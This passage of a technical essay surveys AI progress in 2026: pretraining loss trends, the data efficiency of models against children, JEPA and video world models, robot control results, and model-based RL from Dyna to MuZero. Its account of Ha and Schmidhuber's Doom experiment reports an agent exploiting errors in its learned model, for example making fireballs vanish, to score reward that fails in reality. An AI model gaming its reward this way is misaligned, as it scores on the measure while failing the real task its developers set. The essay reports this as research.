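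Progress along the slow line was uneven. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that it then hardly moved until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that the large improvements began with GPT-5.3. The long pause may therefore be the unusual period, and the gains in 2026 may partly reflect OpenAI catching up.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the discussion site LessWrong, makes this case. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. Once the company had fixed its problems with pretraining, it could apply all that research together and use computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

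Independent evidence supports the part about computing power. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's Josh You estimated that OpenAI began 2025 with about 500,000 of the specialised chips that train models. Continuing the old growth trend would have used around half of them for three months, when OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. Researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. Epoch's researchers expected pretraining to start growing again with GPT-6.

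AI systems may also have helped design their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in March 2026, and 46% in October. They were better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%). Given the March figure, agents probably did not cause a bend in February, since work on the models released around then must have started even earlier. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute and less to automation, but adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

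Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found progress at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. The finding is about scores on an index of benchmarks, not pretraining loss, so it does not contradict OpenAI's account of its own curve.

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, since OpenAI concedes that it has little held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024, which may have distorted the curve. If the new tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and the models before and after the change are not strictly comparable. That could make progress up to 2025 look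 slower than it was, but it could not by itself produce a bend two years later. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base reached a loss of 0.819 on the same code with the same tokenizer, which makes it less likely that the low losses are peculiar to OpenAI's models.

A backlog of research and more compute seem to explain most of the bend. AI's own contribution seems to have started small and grown. The factor of seven is rough because it is based on only 13 models.

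It is harder to say how much of the new ability came from the lower loss. In Pachocki's account, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could use written-out reasoning productively, and models with a loss below 0.8 brought transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. No one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz objects that everything about these models was improving at once, so the correlation does not show that the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, reasoning training made models much more capable at nearly the same loss, which supports the objection. However, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss therefore seems to be a good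 measure of what pretraining contributes, which is only part of what a finished model can do.

### The breakthrough people had asked for, in text

Text prediction was an extraordinary success by the standards of 2015. Training on this single objective, without labels written for the purpose, produced systems that translate, write programs, answer questions about law and medicine, and learn many new tasks from a few examples. On tasks that can be put into words, large language models come close to LeCun and Misra's idea of a generalist system.

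The main reason to doubt that text prediction removed the bottleneck is that people have already interpreted the world that text describes. LeCun wanted machines to learn as infants do, by observing the world, whereas a language model learns from what people wrote after observing it. People describing a kitchen have already divided it into objects such as cups, plates and kettles, and they mostly mention what they think is worth telling, leaving out details such as flickering reflections. When a model learns to predict the last word of "she filled the kettle", that word is something close to a label, though nobody had to annotate the data. The subject matter makes up a large share of the information in a sentence but, as Graves had shown, only a tiny share of the information in a picture. This is one reason video has proved harder to learn from than text.

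In 2018, Graves and Ranzato were still missing a method for extracting the signal. Text prediction supplied one, but it depends partly on people having already extracted much of that signal. The achievement is still real, since nobody wrote the web as training data and the model has to work out what the words mean. But because the method relies on this earlier human work, its success with text is weak evidence that it will work on raw observation.

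### Millions of words and trillions

The other obvious difference from children is the amount of data. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest in training language models on little text, estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or less than 100 million by the age of 13. GPT-4's roughly 10 trillion tokens are about 7.5 trillion words, at the usual rate of three words to four tokens. That is at least 75,000 times as many as a child hears by 13.

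Children also learn from what they see, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not a factor of 75,000. LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry around 2 million bytes a second. That makes about 10¹⁴ bytes, more than twice as much as GPT-4's training text at four bytes per token. If every byte counted equally, children would not be more efficient learners than GPT-4. But most of what the eyes send is redundant, and children who are blind from birth still learn to speak fluently.

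BabyLM is a contest that tests how much of the gap better methods can close. Contestants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. The text includes a good deal of transcribed speech and children's books. The contest's tests concentrate on grammar and on understanding short texts. The winning entries in the first round, in 2023, scored higher on them than models trained on trillions of words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. Most entries that year scored only slightly above chance on a test of basic knowledge about objects, space and people. Contestants could also train on pictures with captions, but no entry in that category beat the organisers' baseline models.

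A model therefore seems able to learn most of English grammar, but not much about the world, from as many words as a child encounters. Models may need trillions of words mainly to learn about the world, which children do partly by looking at things and handling them.

Even the result about grammar needs qualifying, because many contestants trained their models on the same text dozens or hundreds of times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The organisers also found that entries that used more computing power tended to do better. For 2025 they limited training to ten passes, so that a model sees at most a billion words, counting repeats. That is still more repetition than a child gets, though the difference may be smaller than it seems, since people also replay experiences in memory.

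### Do models generalise worse than people?

The amount of data would matter less if models, once trained, learned new things as easily as people do. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a fundamental problem. He described asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model introduces a second bug, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared such models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. Another student does nearly as well after 100 hours, and most people would expect that student to have the better career.

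Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finds evidence for this in AI companies' spending. An industry builds environments where models practice using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, whereas people do not have to rehearse every program they might need. Patel argues that this preparation would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that if they are not, general AI is not imminent. One of Patel's examples is a biologist who had to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a network for that. Patel agrees but thinks the reply misses the point, because a job contains hundreds of such judgments, which differ between laboratories and from day to day, and nobody can build a training process for each one.

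A common defence of the models is that people start with abilities shaped by evolution, so pretraining should be compared with a childhood plus millions of years of ancestry. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. That suggests to him that people have a better way of learning. His argument is strong but not decisive, because evolution could have given people general habits of attention and reasoning that happen to suit programming.

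Patel considers another defence, that teaching a skill to a model once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He grants this for common tools such as browsers, but not for knowledge specific to one company or task. A commenter on the essay replies that a model might acquire such knowledge within its input, by keeping notes as it works and consulting them later, just as GPT-3 picked up a task from a few examples. The commenter suggests that with enough varied practice, RL might teach models to act in unfamiliar situations, as pretraining taught them common sense. Patel expects progress here, but thinks human-level learning on the job may take another 5 to 10 years.

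The mathematical results of 2026 count against the strongest version of the objection. The solution to an open problem is not in the training data, so a model that finds one cannot have copied it. Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because it has an almost unlimited supply of practice problems whose answers a computer can check. A model can be better than nearly all people at proving theorems and still need thousands of examples to learn how one laboratory prepares its slides.

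The same commenter questions whether each model needs to learn efficiently. If a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, a company that runs tens of thousands of copies and merges what they learn could still master the job sooner than a person would. This works for tasks that many copies can practise at the same time, such as bookkeeping or customer support. It fails where experience is scarce, as in the commenter's example of winning a war, because there aren't 1,000 wars for the copies to learn from.

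## Predicting images, video and the physical world

### Why the method for text does not carry over

A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word. If "left" and "right" are equally likely, it can give 50% to each. This is harder with pictures, because even a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels has 2 to the power of 393,216 possible versions, and no network can output a separate probability for each one.

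The simplest alternative is to have the network output one frame. Training then reduces the squared difference between that frame and the real one, summed over all pixels. Suppose the kitchen robot is filming a white ball rolling across a dark floor towards a table leg, where it is equally likely to bounce left or right. Only two pixels matter, one on each side of the leg. Each is 1 if the ball is there and 0 if it isn't, so the next frame is either (1, 0) or (0, 1).

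If the network predicts (1, 0), its squared error is 0 when the ball goes left and 1² + 1² = 2 when it goes right, an average of 1. If it predicts (½, ½), the error is (½)² + (½)² = ½ every time. Training therefore favours a frame with two grey smudges, although the real ball never looks like that. The same happens with any uncertain quantity *x*. If its average is μ, the expected squared error of a prediction *c* is

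E[(*x* − *c*)²] = Var(*x*) + (μ − *c*)².

The network can only change the second term, which is zero when *c* equals μ, so the best single prediction under squared error is always the average of the possible futures.

Giving each pixel its own probability does not help much. Each of the two pixels has a 50% chance of being white, but exactly one of them will be, and separate probabilities can't express that. A program that drew the pixels independently would show one ball half the time, two balls a quarter of the time and no ball a quarter of the time.

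A network could also use the same method as for text and predict the numbers in a frame one at a time, each given the ones before it. If the left pixel came out white, the right one would then almost certainly come out dark. This works, but it is slow. A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, so one second of video at 24 frames per second takes about 22 million predictions, more than a language model needs to write a hundred novels.

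Most of those predictions would also teach the network little, for the reason Graves gave about textures. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field, where a model that predicts pixels has to work out the position of every blade of grass. Other parts of a video are too easy to predict. *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network can fill in a hidden patch by copying it from the previous frame, without understanding the scene. Designers of earlier systems blocked this shortcut by hiding the same region in every frame, and they hid 90 to 95% of the video.

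### Generating one possible future

One way to deal with an uncertain future is to learn the whole distribution of futures and draw samples from it. Most current video generators do this by diffusion. During training, software adds random noise to a real clip, and the network learns to estimate the noise. Its loss is

‖ε − ε̂(*x*, σ, *c*)‖²,

where ε is the noise, ε̂ is the network's estimate, *x* is the noisy clip, σ is the strength of the noise, and *c* is the context, such as the preceding frames or a written description. To generate a clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

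The results are sharp even though this method also uses squared error, because the model moves towards its estimate in small steps. If the ball's position is −1 for left and +1 for right, and noise of strength σ has turned it into *x*, the best estimate of the original is tanh(*x*/σ²). With strong noise, σ = 2, and *x* = 0.5, the estimate is 0.12, close to the blurred average of 0. The model takes only a small step towards that estimate, then estimates again with less noise. By the time σ has fallen to 0.5, the same *x* gives an estimate of 0.96, which is nearly a definite "right". A different random start could have led to "left". Each sample therefore shows one ball in one place, and many samples together show both futures in the right proportions.

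OpenAI's video generator Sora made this approach famous in 2024. According to the survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), it started a debate about whether such systems are genuine world models. Sora lacked an essential feature of a world model in the RL sense, because its user could not act inside the video. Interactive world generators add this feature. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a person can move around in. It generates 24 frames per second, each based on the earlier frames and the person's latest input, and the scene stays consistent for a few minutes. If the person looks away from a painted wall and back again, the paint is usually still there, even though the system stores no three-dimensional map of the room.

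Genie 3 is strong evidence that a network can learn much about how scenes change by predicting pixels. However, a generated future only has to be plausible, so a clip in which a ball bounces left is a good sample even if the real ball goes right. To estimate how likely each outcome is for each of several hundred possible movements, a robot has to generate many clips, and generating video takes a lot of computing power.

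### Predicting a representation of the future

LeCun proposed the other main response in 2022, under the name joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). "Embedding" is another word for representation. An encoder *E* turns the visible part of a video, *x*, into a representation, and does the same for the hidden part, *y*. A second network, the predictor *P*, tries to get from the first representation to the second. The basic loss is

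‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*(*y*)‖,

the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one. No part of the system ever produces a picture.

The encoder now computes the target itself, so training can change the target. If the flickering reflections on the kettle are unpredictable, an encoder that leaves them out achieves a lower loss than one that records them. After training, the representation should contain mainly what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object.

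This works well for unpredictable details that do not matter, but the ball is a harder case. Nobody can predict which way it will bounce, yet a robot that has to catch it must allow for both directions. An ordinary JEPA predictor gives one answer, so either the encoder drops the ball's direction or the predictor outputs a compromise between the two representations. *VJEPA* (2026), which is unrelated to Meta's V-JEPA models despite its name, instead predicts a probability distribution over future representations. It notes that Meta's V-JEPA still makes a single deterministic prediction. JEPA therefore solves only part of the problem of partial predictability. To solve the rest, it needs to represent several possible outcomes, much as generative models already do.

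### Collapse and its remedies

When training can change the prediction target, the encoder can reduce the loss to zero by mapping every input to the same point. The predictor is then always right if it outputs that point, but the representation contains no information about the input. Researchers call this collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse from dimensional collapse, in which the representations vary in only a few of the available directions. Text predictors and pixel predictors do not have this problem, because training cannot change the next word or the next frame.

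Several ways to prevent representation collapse existed before 2025. Contrastive methods train an encoder to give related inputs similar representations and different inputs dissimilar ones. VICReg, which LeCun helped develop, penalises a representation if any component varies too little across inputs or if two components carry the same information. Other systems use a pretrained encoder and keep it fixed, which limits them to what that encoder already represents.

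The V-JEPA models keep two copies of the encoder. Training adjusts the first copy, the student, to bring its predictions closer to the output of the second copy, the teacher. The teacher's parameters follow a slow moving average of the student's, and training does not adjust them directly to reduce the loss, a restriction called a stop-gradient. The loss would be zero if both copies gave the same constant output for every input, but training does not usually reach that solution, and nobody fully understands why. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) note in *LeWorldModel* that the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined objective.

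Balestriero and LeCun compare this collection of safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole. To replace it, they ask what shape the cloud of representations should have if the designer does not know which tasks will come later. They prove that an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud that follows a bell curve in every direction, gives the smallest worst-case error. If the cloud is long in one direction and thin in another, a task that depends on the thin direction is harder to learn from a few examples.

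Checking the shape of a cloud in a thousand dimensions directly would be impractical. The regulariser in LeJEPA, called SIGReg, uses a theorem that a cloud has the right shape if and only if its shadow along every line does. At each training step it picks some random directions, projects the representations onto each one and compares the result with a standard bell curve. For projected values *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ, one version of the penalty is

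∫ |(1/*n*) Σ e^(i*tu*ⱼ) − e^(−*t*²/2)|² e^(−*t*²/2) d*t*.

The first term inside the bars is a function that identifies the distribution of the data, and the second is the corresponding function for a bell curve. If the encoder has collapsed and every *u*ⱼ is 0, the first term equals 1 everywhere and the penalty is about 0.41 in every direction. For a large batch that follows the bell curve, the penalty is close to 0.

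SIGReg also detects failures that satisfy VICReg's conditions. If points lie along the two strokes of an X, their coordinates can have the correct variance and be uncorrelated, so they pass VICReg's checks. But when the points are projected onto one of the strokes, half of them land exactly on zero, which clearly fails SIGReg's comparison with a bell curve.

The LeJEPA loss has two terms, the prediction error and SIGReg, balanced by one number. It needs no teacher and no stop-gradient, and takes about 50 lines of code. A large network trained this way on unlabelled ImageNet pictures named the objects in them with 79% accuracy after the researchers added one trained layer. Maes and colleagues applied the same regulariser to a world model with actions, in which the predictor receives the current representation and the agent's next movement. Their model has only 15 million parameters, trains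 without reward on one graphics chip in a few hours, and plans up to 48 times faster than models built on large pretrained encoders. The tasks were simple simulations, such as pushing a block into position.

### From a million hours of video to a robot arm

The most direct test of whether a machine can learn about the physical world largely by watching is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025. Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, first trained an encoder with about 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video, by hiding patches and predicting their representations. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and a record of the gripper's movements. The system received no rewards, and no labels indicating what the robot was trying to do or whether it had succeeded.

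To use the model, a person gives the robot a photograph of the desired result. The planner tries 800 random movements in the model and keeps the ones whose predicted representation is closest to that of the photograph. It then samples new movements similar to those and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the best movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

The researchers tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. In both laboratories, they compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements. In the second, they also compared it with Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, which they had adapted to robot control using the same collection of robot recordings. Each figure is the percentage of successful attempts.

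| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 | 0 | 60 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 | – | 60 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 | – | 70 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 | 0 | 50 |

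Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds despite considering ten times as many candidates. At 4 minutes per movement, picking up a cup and putting it down takes more than an hour.

These are impressive results for a model that had never seen either room, but each laboratory tried each task only ten times. The systems also differ in size, training data and method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of predicting representations instead of pixels. The researchers knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and a team with more practice might have done better. For picking and placing, V-JEPA 2 was given two photographs of intermediate stages, which supplied part of the plan. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Longer plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the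 number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

Progress since then has been quick. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) changed the loss so that the visible patches also contribute to training, which made the representation more precise about where things are. Success at grasping on real robots rose by 20 percentage points. Kuhn and colleagues applied SIGReg to video and, on a small data set, matched or beat V-JEPA 2's accuracy at recognising objects and actions with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computing power. Their method discards 95% of the patches at random and compares a whole clip with cropped versions of the same moments, so it learns from video without predicting the future.

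Video also leaves out some of what a robot needs. Forces are hard to see, which limits learning from cameras, whatever the architecture. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) describes a model that learned about contact from videos of hands and a small amount of touch-sensor data. It grasped and lifted an object in 43 of 50 test scenes, compared with 27 for a planner based on V-JEPA 2.1.

### When the model recovers the true state of the world

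A robot can succeed at a task with a representation that mixes up a cup's position with its colour, and then fail when the cup is a different colour. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) worked out conditions under which such mixing cannot happen. They consider a world described by several hidden variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints. The camera image is an unknown and possibly very complicated function of these variables, and the network sees only pairs of images from nearby moments.

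They make three assumptions about the world. The hidden variables are independent of one another. Their overall distribution stays the same over time. And the next value of each variable is a function of its present value plus random noise that does not depend on that value. The main theorem adds that the variables follow a bell curve and change according to

*z*′ = ρ*z* + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where *z* is the present value, *z*′ the next one, η is fresh bell-curve noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar successive moments are.

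In such a world, the best possible solution to LeJEPA's training task recovers the hidden variables exactly, except that it may rotate or reflect the whole set, because any distortion makes successive representations less alike. A linear representation of a hidden variable has a correlation of ρ from one moment to the next, a purely quadratic one ρ², and a cubic one ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. A network that makes successive representations as similar as it can, while keeping the cloud of representations round, must therefore represent the hidden variables linearly.

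The second theorem is the converse, that among all worlds that satisfy the three assumptions, the guarantee holds only if the hidden variables follow a bell curve. Klindt and colleagues also prove that narrowly missing the training objective causes only small errors, and that planning with the learned representation gives the same actions as planning with the true state, provided rotation doesn't change how plans are scored. They checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

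They then tested the theory on images of a simulated arm with two joints. In one version, they drew the joint angles from a bell curve with the same spread for both joints. This explores all directions equally, but it isn't uniform, since a uniform distribution would break the theorem's condition. The representation was almost a straight-line function of the true angles, with an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. In the other version, the images came from 10,000 recorded episodes in which an RL policy controlled the arm, and the *R*² never exceeded 0.5. When the two images in a pair were consecutive frames, a simple readout from the representation recovered one joint's angle fairly well and the other's not at all. When the images were eight frames apart, it recovered about 80% of the variation in each angle, so the representation contained much of the information in a distorted form.

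The experiment suggests that an agent pursuing a goal collects poor data for learning how the world works. A robot that only wipes tables, for example, rarely sees its arm anywhere else. This matters for the emergence view because its agents pursue reward. The experiment is limited evidence, though, because the RL data violated several assumptions at once. The angles did not follow a bell curve, the two joints moved at different speeds, and the angles wrapped around at the joints' limits. Data collected without any goal could have the same faults, and an agent with many goals might collect data with fewer of them.

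The assumptions are also hard to meet in a real kitchen, where the position of a cup and the position of the water inside it are not independent. The main theorem requires the next position to cluster around one value, which excludes the ball that bounces left or right. The theorem covers only the state of the world, so a robot still has to learn what its actions do.

Existing models fall well short of the ideal. Tech Times reports on stable-worldmodel, a benchmark built by a team that again includes LeCun and Balestriero. One model pushed a simulated block to its target in about 51% of attempts. Success fell to about 12% when the researchers changed the colour of the agent pushing the block, and to about 6% when they changed the background colour. A model's accuracy in predicting the next representation was a poor indicator of whether its plans would work under such changes. In November,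 NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) announced a project from LeCun's group at New York University that tries to fix this by letting the world model keep learning while the robot is planning.

### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has not changed his mind about what is missing. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to build world models based on JEPA. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, although LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that it had no product or research result of its own at the time. LeCun accepts that language models are useful, especially for writing code. But he told Wired that their progress is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", as quoted in The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that at a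 conference in Paris in July, he repeated his comparison between what a child has seen and the text a chatbot is trained on.

Pascale Fung, a co-founder of AMI, gave a fuller version of the case at ICML, a machine-learning conference, that same month. In the Chinese text of the talk, 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, Fung argues that language models, which learn only from descriptions, cannot predict forces such as gravity or friction in real settings. An invented fact may do little harm in a text, but it may cause a robot to crash into something. Fung also showed results from tests of physical understanding. On PhysBench, people scored 95.9%, while the best model that combines language and vision scored below 52%. On PAI-Bench, people scored 93.2% and models about 65%.

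Those gaps are large, but some of the models in Fung's comparisons were old, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. JEPA models did better than general-purpose ones on IntPhys 2, a test of intuitive physics, but also scored below people. The results are therefore stronger evidence that understanding the physical world is an unsolved problem than that JEPA is the solution.

The case against LeCun is that other methods have kept advancing without JEPA. Genie 3 predicts pixels, which LeCun says wastes most of a model's capacity, yet it can keep a scene coherent for minutes. Language models have learned to take in images and video as well as text, and robotics researchers have trained them to control robots by outputting movements. One of these vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeds in about 95% of the simulated household tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. *JEPA-ICL* (2026)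 reports 97.6% for a JEPA-based controller, but both scores are so close to 100% that they hardly show which model is better.

In a more interesting result for JEPA from the same paper, its controller watched a video of a person doing a task and then did the task itself. It succeeded 80% of the time on tasks from its training, 12 percentage points more often than the next best system. This resembles how GPT-3 did text tasks from examples in its prompt, though the controller still needed further training for unfamiliar tasks.

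The two approaches are also merging. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) added V-JEPA 2's representations to a basic vision-language-action model and raised its success rate on LIBERO by 7.4%. When a real robot had to put a yellow bowl on a plate, the combined system did better than the original with a fifth of the training examples. Such a system seems to learn what people want done and what objects are for from text, and how things move from video. If so, LeCun is right that a robot needs more than language, but probably wrong that language models are a dead end.

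Video generators and JEPA models differ in architecture, but both learn mainly from recordings that nobody has labelled or rewarded, so the success of either supports LeCun's older claim, made with his cake analogy, that most learning has to come from observation. V-JEPA 2 also favours the direct view, since it learned to represent the world before it was used to control a robot. But it could plan only after it was trained on recordings of a robot arm operated by people. Online video shows what happens but almost never records the commands that caused it. A robot has to get that information elsewhere, most naturally from its own attempts to act.

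## How model-based agents learn, and three meanings of "emerge"

### The loop, from Dyna to "World Models"

A model-based agent gathers its own record of commands and their results in a loop. The kitchen robot moves its arm for a while and stores every frame, command and reward. A training procedure fits the world model to these records so that it can predict what follows a given command. The robot can then use the model to plan, by comparing the predicted results of several movements before making one. It can also practise, by running imagined episodes and adjusting its policy as if they had really happened. When it acts again, its changed behaviour leads to new situations, such as holding a cup for the first time, and it stores these for the next round of training.

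Richard Sutton, later a co-author of the RL textbook, presented an early system of this kind in 1990 and called it Dyna. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, tested it in a maze of 6 by 9 squares, some of them blocked. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. After each real step it took 0, 10 or 100 imagined ones. For an imagined step, it picked a square and a movement, looked up the result in its model, and learned from that result by the same rule as from a real step. The rule moves the value of the agent's square towards

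*r* + γ *e*(*y*),

where *r* is the reward for the step, *e*(*y*) is the current value of the next square, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

Suppose γ is 0.9, all values start at 0, and each update moves a value the whole way to its target. On the first trip the agent learns nothing until its last step, when the square next to the goal gets a value of 1. On the second trip the square before that gets 0.9, and on the third trip the one before that gets 0.81. At one square per trip, a route of 14 steps takes 14 trips to learn. Imagined steps spread the values backwards without more walking. With 100 imagined steps per real step, Dyna usually found the best route by its fourth trip.

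In another test, Sutton opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Only one of three versions of Dyna found it, the one that received a bonus for trying movements it had not made for a long time. The others already had a route that worked, so they had no incentive to explore. An agent that pursues reward does not automatically keep its model of the world complete.

Dyna learned its model without labels, but this was easy because the agent received its exact square as an input. Sutton listed this among the limitations of the results. A robot would have to work out where it is from camera images, and it needs powerful unsupervised learning for that part of the problem.

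Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a related design based on neural networks in the same year. According to Zidan and colleagues, he added a world model to a controller and trained it to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. Because the model was a neural network, the training procedure could calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted outcome, and adjust the controller accordingly.

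The idea became widely known 28 years later, when Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, applied it to video games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes their paper as an explicit homage to the 1990 design, with new tools. Their agent for a car-racing game had three parts, of which the first two learned from 10,000 recorded episodes of random driving:

- The vision part compressed each frame to 32 numbers, and learned to do so by redrawing the frame from them.
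- The memory part predicted the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the driver's action. In doing so it kept a hidden state of 256 numbers.
- The controller multiplied these 288 numbers by adjustable weights to produce steering, acceleration and braking. It had only 3 × 288 + 3 = 867 parameters. Ha and Schmidhuber trained it in the game itself, by trying out 64 variants at a time and basing new ones on those that scored best.

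Only the controller received information about reward. The other 99.98% of the agent's roughly 4.8 million parameters learned from unlabelled experience, which is close to the proportions of LeCun's cake. When the controller used only the compressed frame, the car wobbled and scored 632 on average. When it also used the memory's hidden state, the average rose to 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. Learning to predict clearly helped the agent drive. But the designers chose the prediction objective, so the result does not show that pursuing reward would have produced it.

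In a second game, based on *Doom*, the agent had to dodge fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the learned model and then moved it to the real game. The memory part gave probabilities for several possible next moments, such as a monster firing or not firing. A setting called temperature controlled how random the choice among them was. The scores below are the average number of time steps the agent survived, out of 2,100.

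| Temperature | Inside the learned model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, so the controller reached a nearly perfect score there with a policy that did worse in the real game than random movement, which survived for 210 steps. In early experiments, the controller also found ways of moving that made fireballs in the model vanish as they formed. An agent that practises for reward inside a model tends to find the model's mistakes, because a way of scoring that works only in the model earns as much reward there as one that also works in reality.

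Extra randomness makes such mistakes harder to exploit. A more general remedy is to repeat the loop, with the agent trying its policy in the real world and the model learning from what goes wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber needed only one round for these simple games, but they recommended many for harder ones because an agent may have to become skilled before it can see some parts of its world.

### What Dreamer and MuZero learn to predict

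Two families of agents, Dreamer and MuZero, have developed the idea in different directions. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced Dreamer in *Dream to Control* (2019) and later improved it. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes Dreamer as a version of Dyna for camera images. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced DeepMind's MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019).

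In the third version of Dreamer, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe, a network keeps a running memory of what the agent has seen and done. Before each frame arrives, a predictor uses this memory to guess the frame's code, a compact representation of it. When the frame arrives, an encoder computes the actual code. The memory and the code together form the model's state, *s*. The loss for one time step is

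*L* = −ln *p*(*x* | *s*) − ln *p*(*r* | *s*) − ln *p*(*c* | *s*) + *D* + 0.1 *D*′.

The first term measures how badly a decoder redraws the frame *x* from the state. The next two do the same for the reward *r* and for *c*, which records whether the episode continues. *D* and *D*′ both measure the gap between the guessed code and the actual one, using the same penalty by which cross-entropy exceeds entropy. Training on *D* adjusts only the guess, to bring it closer to the code, while training on *D*′ adjusts only the encoder, to make its codes easier to guess. A gap below 1 nat counts as 1, so that training does not make the codes trivially predictable at the expense of their content.

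The decoder reconstructs the current frame rather than a future one, so it does not have to blur several possible futures together. The predictor handles uncertainty about the future by assigning probabilities to different codes. Once the model is good enough to be useful, Dreamer starts from recorded situations and uses the model to generate sequences of states about 16 steps long. It trains a policy on the rewards predicted for these states, without needing to decode them into images.

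MuZero has no decoder. One network turns the observations so far into a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state. A third outputs a policy and a value for any hidden state. To choose a move, MuZero searches through sequences of actions inside this model, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. It stores what happened, and training then starts from a recorded moment and runs the model forward for *K* = 5 steps, using the actions that the agent really took. The loss is

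*L* = Σₖ [ℓ(*u*ₖ, *r*ₖ) + ℓ(*V*ₖ, *v*ₖ) + ℓ(π*ₖ*, *p*ₖ)] + *c*‖θ‖²,

where each ℓ measures an error, though not always by the same formula. The model's reward *r*ₖ should match the real reward *u*ₖ. Its value *v*ₖ should match *V*ₖ, which comes from the final result of the game or from the rewards over the next several steps plus an estimate of the rest. Its policy *p*ₖ should match π*ₖ*, the policy that the search recommended. Since the search looks for actions that lead to high predicted rewards, this target also comes from reward in the end. The last term, in which *c* is a small constant, discourages large parameters θ.

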